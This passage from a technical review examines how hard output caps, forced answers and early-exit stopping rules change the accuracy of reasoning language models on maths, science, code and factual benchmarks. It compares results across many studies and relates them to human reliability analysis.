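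Su and colleagues report only the share of correct answers, so their results don't separate wrong answers from missing ones. They also describe no step that makes a model answer when its tokens run out. A response cut off mid-reasoning scores zero, even if the reasoning was going well. The formula for Qwen3-8B would predict low scores in these conditions even if the model was not confused.

The results for code fit this simpler account. At a 30% cap, Gemini got 43% right when reasoning in code and 0% when reasoning in comments. Su and colleagues suggest that a half-written loop still conveys what the programmer meant. But they took the answer from the code's output, and a program cut off in the middle of a loop usually won't run, so the correct answers more likely came from programs short enough to finish.

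Su and colleagues offer the misleading effect as a hypothesis. Testing it would require giving a model the same number of tokens to answer with and without an unfinished chain of reasoning in its context. One result from Nie and colleagues comes close to this test. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 87.0% in no-thinking mode with 256 tokens to answer. It scored 67.6% with the same mode and answer limit when it was first given 256 tokens of its own reasoning, which was nearly always unfinished.

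The unfinished chain seems to have done harm here, though perhaps not by misleading the model. Output averaged 255 tokens for the reasoning alone and 263 for both passes, so the answer in the second pass seems to have taken about eight tokens. Without the chain, the model wrote 147 tokens and worked the problem out. The same drop would occur if the model treated unfinished work as finished and went straight to a number. Experiments that force an answer from a partial chain can separate these possibilities better than a hard cap can.

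### How much depends on the marking

Missing answers are hard to count because an unfinished chain may contain the right answer. If Nie and colleagues had given no credit to unfinished chains, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 512 tokens would have been 37.0% (0.374 × 0.990) instead of 56.9%. They say that accuracy falls below 6% without any help in finding answers, but that figure cannot be the score under a strict cap, since the finished chains alone contribute 37 points. It appears to count only the 6.1% of responses that contain an explicit "final answer" marker.

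Marking probably matters even more in the benchmark by Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, which covers 14 basic tasks such as sorting a list, dividing two numbers or finding a median. Among the models they tested were three versions of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft:

| Model | Average tokens without the cap | Accuracy without the cap | Accuracy at 1,024 tokens |
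|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 6,066 | 72.2% | 53.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 6,781 | 69.5% | 44.3% |
| Phi-4 (no reasoning training) | 379 | 78.9% | Not listed |

The introduction to the benchmark describes a collapse "from 72% to 44%", but this combines the first model's starting score with the second model's final score. The actual falls are 18.8 and 25.2 points. The cap should have little effect on ordinary Phi-4, which normally needs well under half of the 1,024 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues also plot steep losses at this cap for the Qwen3 family, whose models average between about 2,850 and 3,600 tokens without a cap.

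The scores fell sharply, but how high they stayed is more surprising. Phi-4-reasoning still got more than half the problems right with a cap of only 17% of its average output length, which is well within the range where SPAR-H would treat failure as certain.

The capped responses averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so nearly all must have reached the limit or come very close. Most of the correct answers therefore probably came from unfinished responses. The marking software looks for an answer first in a box, then after phrases like "The answer is", then in blocks of code, and finally in the last line. It could easily find an answer that the model had reached early and was still checking.

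Srivastava and colleagues found a lot of repeated checking when they annotated about 5,000 responses by hand. On one division problem, Phi-4-reasoning verified its answer three times and used 1,456 tokens, while ordinary Phi-4 used 47. A cap that cuts off the second and third checks doesn't lower the score if the grader accepts an answer given in the reasoning, but a customer whose application shows only the final answer would see nothing.

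Another approach is to leave unfinished responses out of the count. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) considered this in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, which compared theories of what language models can compute with the performance of real ones. They gave GPT-5 a range of formal tasks at medium reasoning effort, with a budget of more than 4,096 tokens, and marked any response that used up the budget as incorrect. Responses ran out of tokens mainly on binary addition, where the numbers had up to 128 digits and every digit of the sum had to be right.

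Altabaa and colleagues report that leaving these responses out would not change which tasks they class as easy or hard. This supports their classification, but the classes depend only on whether accuracy reaches 90% at the largest size, so accuracy could change considerably without affecting them. For a comparison with human operators, leaving out unfinished responses would be a serious mistake, because it removes the failures that the cap causes. It would raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 512 tokens from 56.9% to 99.0%.

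## How much accuracy is lost when a model must answer from unfinished reasoning?

Under a hard cap on output length, a model can fail simply because it has no room left to reply. Forcing an answer removes those failures, so it better measures how much accuracy is lost when reasoning is cut short.

The usual method is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced as a simple way to control how long a model reasons. It works in both directions:

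- To cut reasoning short, the software inserts the marker that ends the chain once the model reaches the limit. It can also add the words "Final Answer:". The model then gives the best answer it has.
- To prolong reasoning, the software blocks that marker when the model tries to stop, and can add the word "Wait" so that the model carries on.

In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait", it recounts and finds three.

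Muennighoff and colleagues tested the method on s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. Their benchmarks were the 30 AIME problems from 2024, MATH-500, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| s1-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Forced answer at about 30,000 tokens | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
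| "Wait" added twice | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Best result with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The limit of 30,000 tokens is high enough that it affects only chains stuck in a loop. Forcing an answer from these chains gained two problems on MATH-500 and two on GPQA Diamond. The best AIME score came at about 7,320 thinking tokens, after the software had repeatedly stopped the model from finishing by adding "Wait" to its reasoning. That score is only two problems better than the score without forcing, which is weak evidence that prolonging the reasoning helps. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and adding too many could send the model into a loop.

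Muennighoff and colleagues also tried sampling answers to each AIME problem until one came in under a set length, instead of cutting a long chain short. With a limit of 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 attempts per problem. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit, whereas with budget forcing it rose. They suspect that the model tends to be on the right track from the start in short chains, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. The accuracy of chains that end early on their own is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a model will be when a longer chain is cut off.

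### Limits at a fixed number of tokens

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) report a more detailed series of measurements in *ThinkBit*, a study of how to compress reasoning models. They stopped their baseline, a small uncompressed model called Qwen3-1.7B, at five points in its reasoning on MATH-500 and asked for an answer each time.

| Thinking tokens | Accuracy | Failure rate | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
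| 1,000 | 74.2% | 25.8% | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 77.0% | 23.0% | 2.3 |
| 4,000 | 82.4% | 17.6% | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 1.4 |
| 16,000 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| Up to 32,000, no forcing | 90.2% | 9.8% | 1 |

Accuracy rises by three to five percentage points with each doubling of the reasoning budget, up to 16,000 tokens. At that budget, the scores with and without a forced answer differ by only one problem. With 1,000 tokens, the model still solves about four fifths as many problems as it does with 16,000.

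Accuracy falls much less when a model is made to answer than when a hard cap cuts it off. Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, which has nearly five times as many parameters, scored 54.8% on MATH-500 when its reasoning and answer had to share 2,048 tokens. The smaller model scores 77.0% when it can reason for 2,000 tokens and then has to answer. The tests also differ in how they count tokens, because the forced answer comes on top of the 2,000 and may include some further working.

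A compressed model can be more accurate when it is cut off early. Compression stores each of the model's weights in about two bits instead of 16, which saves memory but damages the reasoning. One widely available compressed version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 41.4% when Sukthanker and Cameron forced an answer after 1,000 tokens, but 27.8% when they let it run for up to 32,000. In a separate test, it finished only 56% of its chains of reasoning, so a long budget often produced no answer.

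This model has a failure ratio of about 0.8 at 1,000 tokens under the usual definition, which wrongly suggests that a smaller token budget made it more reliable. The ratio is misleading because an ample budget is a fair baseline only if the model normally finishes within it, as the uncompressed version does.

### Limits at a fraction of the chain

In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut every reasoning chain at the same fraction of its length. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, where its full chains averaged about 2,391 tokens.

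After each cut they added a sentence beginning "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer" and let the model complete it. They then checked how many of the problems that the model had originally solved were still correct:

- with the first three quarters of the chain, over 90%
- with the first half, about three quarters
- with the first quarter, nearly half.

All three cuts would mean certain failure if the time required were the full length of the chain.

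Han and colleagues say that keeping three quarters of the chain gives "almost no accuracy loss". Their own figure allows for a loss of up to a tenth of the correct answers, which matters more than it sounds. Let A be the original accuracy, r the share of correct answers that survive the cut, and e the share of wrong answers that become right. Then:

accuracy after the cut = A × r + (1 − A) × e

In a made-up example, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it finishes reasoning. When it is cut off, 90% of those answers stay correct and a fifth of the wrong ones become correct. Accuracy falls seven points, to 0.81 + 0.02 = 83%. A safety analyst would care about the failure rate, which rises from 10% to 17%.

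As Han and colleagues shortened the reasoning chains, a larger share of wrong answers became right. They take this as a sign that extra reasoning sometimes misleads the model. That may be true, but some of the effect could be luck, since an unsure model will sometimes give the right answer if asked again at a different point in its reasoning.

### How guessing limits the loss

On mathematics problems without answer choices, a model that has made no progress will rarely answer correctly. A blind guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right on an AIME problem, compared with one in four on a multiple-choice question with four options.

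If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, and each question has m options, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ m

On four-option questions, random guessing keeps average accuracy at 25% or above, however little the model has worked out. Guessing also hides part of the loss from unfinished reasoning. When the share of questions the model can answer without guessing (k) falls by 20 points, accuracy falls by 15, because the model guesses correctly on a quarter of the questions it can no longer answer. With ten options, accuracy falls by 18 points.

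The floor also caps the failure ratio. A model that normally fails on 12% of four-option questions can fail on at most about 75% when it is reduced to guessing, a ratio of just over six. Such a test could not show a tenfold increase in failures even if the limit had made all the model's reasoning useless.

In practice the floor is usually higher, since a model may know the answer without reasoning or be able to rule out some options. Wang and colleagues measured this directly. They collected reasoning chains from 15,377 runs of seven models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, then worked out what would have happened under different limits. If a chain had finished within the limit, they kept its answer. Otherwise they gave the unfinished chain back to the same model and asked for an immediate answer.

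The models had little chance to continue reasoning in their answers. Five received instructions not to solve or explain anything and could write at most 48 tokens. For the other two, the software closed the reasoning chain, added "Answer:" and took the first option letter that followed.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Accuracy with forced answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (question only) | 53.4% |
| 500 | 65.5% |
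| 1,000 | 70.1% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% |
| 2,000 | 73.1% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% |
| 8,000 | 76.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% |
| Full reasoning | 76.9% |

Complete reasoning raises accuracy by 23.5 points over no reasoning. The first 500 tokens provide about half of that gain, and the first 2,000 provide more than four fifths.

Most of these totals include many questions on which the model finished reasoning before the limit. At 1,500 tokens, about 55% of the chains had already finished, averaged across models and benchmarks. The overall loss of 5.2 points therefore comes from the other 45%, where forced answers were right 56.4% of the time and the loss was roughly 12 points. The 12-point figure is the better measure of how much accuracy a model loses when it is actually cut off.

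### Long chains that hardly matter

The average also conceals large differences between the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Chains unfinished at 1,500 tokens | Full reasoning | Forced answer at 1,500 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64% | 88.3% | 72.9% | 15.4 points |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 50% | 66.3% | 59.7% | 6.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 27% | 86.1% | 84.3% | 1.8 points |
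| MedXpertQA (specialist medicine) | 64% | 48.9% | 47.5% | 1.4 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | 20% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 1.0 point |

The limit interrupts the same share of chains on GPQA Diamond and MedXpertQA, but the accuracy loss is eleven times as large on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.8 Flash's median chain on MedXpertQA is 7,833 tokens long, so a 1,500-token limit cuts off most of its reasoning.

Models lose less accuracy on MedXpertQA partly because they get only about half of its questions right with full reasoning, so they have fewer correct answers to lose. The useful part of the reasoning also seems to come earlier. Wang and colleagues gave a separate model the first tenth of each chain of reasoning. Compared with seeing the question alone, this raised the model's accuracy by 8.6 points on MedXpertQA but lowered it by 0.4 points on GPQA Diamond, where the model needed the later reasoning to improve.

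If natural chain length is used to measure the time required, these two benchmarks have similar budget ratios at 1,500 tokens and should show similar losses. They don't, so natural chain length is a very poor measure of the time required here.

### Is the chain too short, or is the model bad at using it?

The separate model was Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI. It does not write any text. It takes the question, the options and the last 1,000 or so tokens of the unfinished chain, and gives each option a score in a single pass. Wang and colleagues compared its choices with the answers that the original model gave when forced:

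| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Original model | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (question only) | 53.4% | 68.0% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% |

At 1,500 tokens, Jev comes within about a point of the accuracy of full reasoning. This does not necessarily mean that the unfinished chains already contained nearly everything needed to answer and that the original models failed to use it.

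That is doubtful, because Jev gets 68.0% right without seeing any reasoning (first row of the table), more than the original models get with 500 tokens of it. Much of its lead could come from questions it can answer without the reasoning.

GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, is a better comparison because it starts from almost the same level as the original models. Given only the question and choosing among fixed options, as Jev does, it scores 54.2%. With the chains cut at 1,500 tokens, it scores 72.9%, only 1.2 points more than the original models. At 4,000 tokens, it scores slightly lower than they do.

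A further check by Wang and colleagues supports this. It used 3,455 cases that Jev and Luna had both got wrong without any reasoning, with Luna tested in two ways. When given the last part of the completed chain, Jev got about 34% of these cases right, as did Luna in both tests. Jev was no better than Luna at recovering an answer from someone else's reasoning, but it was a little better at keeping an already correct answer when given an early, unfinished piece of a chain.

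Most of the loss from a forced answer probably reflects reasoning the model has not yet done. The method of asking for the answer still matters for some models. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the two models for which the software wrote "Answer:", lost 10.1 points at 1,500 tokens, while the five models that received a written request lost 4.2 points on average. These are different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another method might have produced better forced answers.

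### Does a bigger problem need a bigger budget?

An HRA analyst can often see why one fault will take longer to diagnose than another. For a language model, problem size is an obvious first explanation to test. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined it with 12 standard computing tasks, such as sorting a list or finding numbers in it that add up to a target. The lists had 10 to 100 entries, with 32 examples at each size.

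Five models with openly available weights each wrote one long chain per example, up to 16,000 tokens. If a chain ended early, a prompt told the model to continue. Wu and colleagues then cut the chain at points from 1,000 tokens upwards and asked for an answer at each. They summarised each task in a single score:

LLM Complexity = 1 − (area under the accuracy curve ÷ width of the budget range)

The score is the average failure rate across the range of token budgets, measured on a logarithmic scale so that going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens counts as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. For the MATH-500 series from Qwen3-1.7B, the average failure rates over the four doublings are 24.4%, 20.3%, 15.8% and 12.0%, which gives a score of about 0.18.

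The score rose with list length on the harder tasks but hardly changed on the easier ones. On the task of finding the four numbers whose sum comes closest to a target, the accuracy of a 253-billion-parameter model at 10,000 tokens did not fall steadily as the list grew. Wu and colleagues suggest that models often try a few plausible candidates instead of searching the whole list, so extra entries may add little work.

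The theoretical difficulty of a task was an even worse guide. Computer scientists class sorting as easy and the subset-sum problem, deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, as hard. Yet with 80 numbers, the same model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset-sum. Sorting requires a long answer, and one misplaced number makes it wrong. Across the 12 tasks, the rank correlation between theoretical difficulty and the length of the models' output was between 0.01 and 0.21.

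The score can rise even when a larger budget would not help. A task scores 1 whether the model could solve it with 50,000 tokens or could not solve it at any length. The results for the harder tasks could therefore reflect longer reasoning, more errors that no budget would fix, or both.

Chain length itself is a better measure of the task. When Wu and colleagues ranked the tasks by average chain length, the rankings from different models had an average correlation of 0.84, about the same as for rankings by LLM Complexity. Different models produce long chains on roughly the same tasks, so natural chain length is at least partly a property of the task. This suggests that measuring a few chains is a better way to set a budget than estimating from the size of the problem.

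### Sharp thresholds and smooth curves

All these curves fall gradually as the budget shrinks. It doesn't follow that the chance of success on any one problem falls gradually.

Suppose every problem has a minimum number of tokens, sometimes called its token complexity. The model always fails with fewer tokens and always succeeds with that many or more. If three problems have minimums of 400, 1,200 and 5,000 tokens, the model's accuracy is 33% with a budget of 1,000 tokens, 67% with 2,000 and 100% with 6,000. Accuracy at any budget is the share of problems whose minimum is no larger than that budget. With hundreds of problems, accuracy appears to rise smoothly as the budget grows, even though each problem switches abruptly from failure to success.

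Read in this way, the MATH-500 series says how the minimums are spread over the 500 problems:

| Minimum tokens | Problems |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 371 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 14 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 27 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 18 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 20 |
| More than 16,000 | 1 |
| Not solved | 49 |

Strict thresholds cannot fully explain the results, because more reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Han and colleagues found that some wrong answers became right when they cut the reasoning short. One of the compressed models that Sukthanker and Cameron trained scored 44.4% when forced to answer at 4,000 tokens, but 39.2% at 16,000. The counts in the table are therefore net changes, and some problems may have moved in the opposite direction.

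The same smooth curve would appear if the chance of success on each problem rose slowly with the budget. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to force many answers from the same model at the same point on the same problem, and see whether they were nearly all right or nearly all wrong, rather than mixed. Wang and colleagues and Sukthanker and Cameron took only one answer at each point, so their results fit either explanation.

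This distinction matters when comparing models with operators because a human error probability applies to one specified task, while an accuracy curve averages over hundreds of tasks. If the thresholds are sharp, a model with too few tokens for a problem is certain to fail it, as SPAR-H assumes for a crew with inadequate time. The curve's gentle slope would then show only that most problems need far fewer tokens than the model normally spends on them.

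The proportional cuts allow a rough estimate of how many fewer tokens Han and colleagues' model needed than it used. If each problem has a sharp threshold, nearly half of the problems the model could solve needed at most the first quarter of the chain, so natural chain length would overstate the tokens they required by a factor of at least four. About another quarter of the problems needed between a quarter and half of the chain, and fewer than one in ten needed any of the last quarter.

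## Why can some reasoning be cut at little cost?

A single forced answer at each point in a chain cannot show whether success on a problem comes suddenly or gradually. In *EAT*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) forced 128 answers after every line of reasoning and recorded how many were correct. On many questions the share of correct answers rose early and then levelled off, sometimes after only 10–20% of the token budget. From then on the model could answer correctly every time, so the rest of the chain made no difference to the result.

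This is more direct evidence that models reason for longer than they need to when no limit is set. If a model could answer reliably after a fifth of its chain, a limit at half the chain would leave it more than enough reasoning.

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) calls this shorter length the "hindsight-optimal reasoning length", defined as the earliest point at which a finished chain has reached the answer the model eventually gives. It is closer to SPAR-H's time required than the full length is, but nobody can find it until the chain is complete. The definition applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, so a model that settles on a wrong answer at token 600 has a length of 600, even if a correct solution would have taken 5,000.

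### How early a model holds its answer

The text of a chain can lag behind what the model has computed. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this lag with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They trained the probe to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, then compared its predictions with forced answers and with the judgement of a second language model that read only the unfinished chain.

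On a cleaned-up version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, the probe and the forced answers usually matched the final choice from the start. The second model could not identify that choice until much later. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of 522 chains. In one of them, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

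The result was different on GPQA Diamond, which has harder questions that take several steps. All three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates as DeepSeek-R1 reasoned. The model had to work out the answer, so an early cut would have removed reasoning it needed. Weaker models also need more of their reasoning. On the MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

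Boppana and colleagues then stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached a set confidence, and took the probe's choice as the answer. On MMLU, a 95% threshold kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% and saved 50%. In their abstract, however, they report savings of 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with "similar accuracy", so the saving on GPQA Diamond, the harder test, is particularly uncertain.

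If a model that normally fails on 10% of questions kept 97% of its performance after losing two thirds of its reasoning chain, its failure rate would rise only to 12.7%.

### How an early-exit method decides

Nguyen and colleagues describe a general procedure in which software applies a sufficiency test at each checkpoint, such as the end of a paragraph or the word "Wait". A stopping rule compares the test score with a threshold, and the software then either lets the model continue from the same place or forces it to answer.

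The methods differ mainly in how they test whether the model has reasoned enough. TERMINATOR uses the model's hidden states, its internal activations at each token. Nagle and colleagues had a language model find where each of many finished chains of reasoning first reached its final answer. They then trained a classifier to predict from the hidden states, at every token, whether that point had passed. TERMINATOR ends the reasoning once most of the last ten predictions are positive.

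DEER relies on token confidence. As Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, explain, it waits for a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction, and prompts the model for a trial answer. If that answer has l tokens, and p₁ to pₗ are the highest probabilities the model gives to any token at each position, then:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₗ)^(1/l)

For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the confidence is about 0.96, so with a threshold of 0.95 the software would stop the chain there.

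DynaSor prompts the model for a trial answer at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, and stops the reasoning when several answers in a row are the same. DTSR instead prompts the model to judge whether its reasoning is sufficient.

These checks use tokens too. Wang and colleagues tried a rule that counts the different answers among several trial answers at one checkpoint. It worked well only with 16 or more trial answers, and generating that many used most of the tokens.

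Their own method, EAT, avoids trial answers. At each checkpoint, the software temporarily closes the chain and measures the model's uncertainty about the next token as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and H is zero when one token has probability 1. The software stops the reasoning once H levels off. This cut token use by 12–22% on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without reducing accuracy.

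On GPQA Diamond, however, Wang and colleagues report token savings only on questions the model eventually solved reliably. On many of the others, H never settled and the model used its whole budget, so a rule like this may save no tokens on problems the model can't solve.

### Ten methods on the same chains

Most studies of early exit focus on mathematics and science. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods on eight benchmarks, including code and factual questions. They used five models small enough to run many times: Gemma 4 E4B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and R1-Qwen3-8B.

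Each model first reasoned about a question for up to 32,000 tokens, and the software stored this chain of reasoning. The software then ran every stopping method on the same chain, giving it only the text up to the current checkpoint. When a method stopped the reasoning, the model wrote a new answer from that point. Because all the methods used the same chains, differences between their results come from where they stopped, apart from some randomness in the answers.

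The audit also includes a best-budget oracle. For each question, it picks the smallest tested budget at which the model answered correctly. This requires the answer key, so the oracle serves only as a reference point.

The averages across the five models are:

| | Maths and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-budget oracle | 84.2% | 54.5% | 69.4% |
| Full reasoning | 75.7% | 45.2% | 58.3% |
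| Statistical Early Exit | 76.1% | 45.4% | 58.3% |
| PUMA | 70.4% | Not compared | 56.7% |
| EntroCut | 69.9% | 37.0% | 55.2% |
| DEER | 69.7% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| DynaSor | 60.3% | Not compared | 55.3% |
| DTSR-1 (a variant of DTSR) | 57.5% | 35.0% | 54.8% |
| TERMINATOR | 44.9% | 35.5% | 46.1% |
| No-thinking mode | 39.1% | 29.3% | 53.3% |

Statistical Early Exit, which uses measures of uncertainty, kept the accuracy of full reasoning because it hardly shortened the reasoning. PUMA (which uses trial answers), EntroCut (which uses entropy) and DEER shortened it more, but lost five to six points of accuracy in maths and science. Their failure rate rose by about a quarter, from 24% to 30%.

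The averages hide large differences between models. In maths and science, three of the methods and references compare as follows:

| | Full reasoning | DEER | DTSR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 57.3% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 68.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 71.5% | 51.7% |

A test that works on one model can fail badly on another. DTSR-1, for example, lowers Gemma 4 E4B's score by less than half a point but Qwen3.5-9B's by more than 28 points.

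Nguyen and colleagues score each method on both accuracy and token use. They take the share of the possible accuracy gain, from no thinking up to the oracle, that the method achieves, and multiply it by the ratio of the oracle's token use to the method's, capped at one. A method that achieves 80% of the gain with twice the oracle's tokens scores 0.4. In maths and science, the best score for each model was between 0.21 and 0.41. For code it was below 0.15 on every model except Gemma 4 E4B, and on factual questions it was 0.044 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.006 for Qwen3.5-9B.

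Code is difficult because the first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and a function declaration. A model can be confident about those tokens without having a working solution. Nguyen and colleagues allowed longer trial answers for code, but left out DynaSor, PUMA and a similar method because these methods would have needed a complete program at each checkpoint. DEER lost only 2.8 points on code, but its efficiency score was below 0.08 on four of the five models.

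On factual questions, full reasoning was only five points better than none, so there was little accuracy to lose by cutting it. Some methods of stopping partway still scored lower than no reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% with DEER and 52.4% in no-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B also did worse on grade-school maths than it did without reasoning when Nie and colleagues made it answer from 256 tokens of its own reasoning.

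The audit's results for TERMINATOR are hard to reconcile with those of its developers. Nagle and colleagues report that it shortened reasoning chains by 14–55% on average across four benchmarks, and achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and length than earlier methods in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the audit, it scored slightly below no-thinking mode on R1-Qwen3-8B in maths and science. But Nguyen and colleagues had to retrain it, and they used only maths problems, whereas the original training data also included science and code. They also seem to have marked the exit points differently. The audit is therefore good evidence that TERMINATOR does not transfer easily, but weaker evidence about how well the original version works.

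The oracle's lead over full reasoning also calls for caution. The oracle counts as correct if the model is right at any tested budget, so lucky guesses raise its score. On a yes-or-no question, three independent random guesses would include a correct one seven times out of eight. Forced answers from the same chain are not independent, but some of the eleven-point lead on factual questions probably comes from having several tries.

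### When the reasoning carries on after the stop

After a forced stop, a model may keep reasoning in its answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, call this spurious termination. The model shows it by writing a second closing marker when it finally stops reasoning and presents its answer.

They counted second markers in four models on five maths and science benchmarks:

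| | With DEER | With DynaSor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

On MATH-500, R1-Distill-14B never wrote a second end-of-reasoning marker when it ended its own reasoning, but it wrote one about 40% of the time when DEER removed at least 90% of the chain. The text before the second marker often contained "Wait" and tended to be longer when more reasoning had been removed.

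A model may continue reasoning in its answer, which can use up most of the apparent saving. DEER cut QwQ-32B's average reasoning from 4,868 tokens to 2,707, a reduction of 44%. But its answers grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%. Accuracy barely changed (83.2% against 83.1%), but this is less impressive when the answers also contain reasoning.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models gave the inserted marker too little weight when generating later tokens. To test this, they added a constant to the marker's attention score. For R1-Distill-14B the constant was 4, which multiplies the marker's weight relative to any other token by about 55. With DEER, the share of responses with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%.

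The result was different for the responses in which reasoning had originally resumed. When Koh and colleagues strengthened the marker, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 such responses from MATH-500, and from 84.1% to 68.2% on 44 similar responses to grade-school problems. The extra reasoning had been making up for some of what the cut removed. An experiment that allows long answers after a forced stop can therefore understate how much accuracy a model loses when its budget is too small.

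Simply preventing the model from writing a second marker made answers longer and reduced accuracy to 69.4%, presumably because the model went on reasoning without a clear way to finish. When a phrase announcing the answer was added before the first marker, the model wrote almost no second markers and accuracy was 74.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the same problem in their audit, where answers could run to 2,048 tokens. They counted reappearing markers and words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". With early exits, they found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers, but in almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. These rates are rough because the count can include ordinary uses of words like "actually".

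No-thinking mode has a similar weakness, because it removes the separate reasoning chain but can leave the model just as many tokens to work with. On MATH-500, Tan and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.2% without thinking and 94.0% with it, but used slightly more tokens without thinking (3,550 against 3,462). A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did cut its output, from 4,100 tokens to 781, and its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 78.0%.

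### Does a correct answer stay correct?

Many stopping rules assume that a model's chance of being right never falls as it reasons. If it can fall, stopping the model early could sometimes improve accuracy by keeping a correct answer that the model would otherwise abandon.

Nguyen and colleagues first took chains where one method had stopped at a correct answer and calculated how often methods that stopped later on the same chain gave a wrong one. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 0.8% on AIME 2026 and 3.6% on MATH-500, but 13.3% on GPQA Diamond. For R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, one of the factual tests, it was 20.6%.

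Some of these reversals are random, since a model can give different answers from the same text. To allow for this, Nguyen and colleagues chose exit points at random and generated eight answers at each. For every pair of points, they measured any drop in accuracy from the earlier to the later one, counting a rise as zero. They then fitted the closest curve that never falls and calculated the average drop that chance alone would produce.

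The observed drop exceeded this by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Accuracy therefore does not rise steadily along every chain, but the excess is small. On gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B, most methods usually failed because they stopped too soon, and less often because they continued past a correct answer that the model then lost.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found much the same in mathematics. They took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer, and let it continue four times from each. The model lost the answer in 3.6% of the continuations. It kept the answer in all four continuations at 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

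They also calculated that a perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one, while saving 39% of the tokens. These estimates are imprecise because each gain amounts to only two problems, out of 110 and 80 test chains respectively, but they fit the low rate of lost answers. The gains are also far below the oracle's average lead of 8.5 points in the audit's maths and science tests, which included multiple-choice questions and so gave more room for lucky guesses.

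Forcing an answer can still cut a model off before it corrects an error. At 90 points where the model had been right, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, 32.2% of its answers were correct. When it could continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time.

### Why long chains look less accurate

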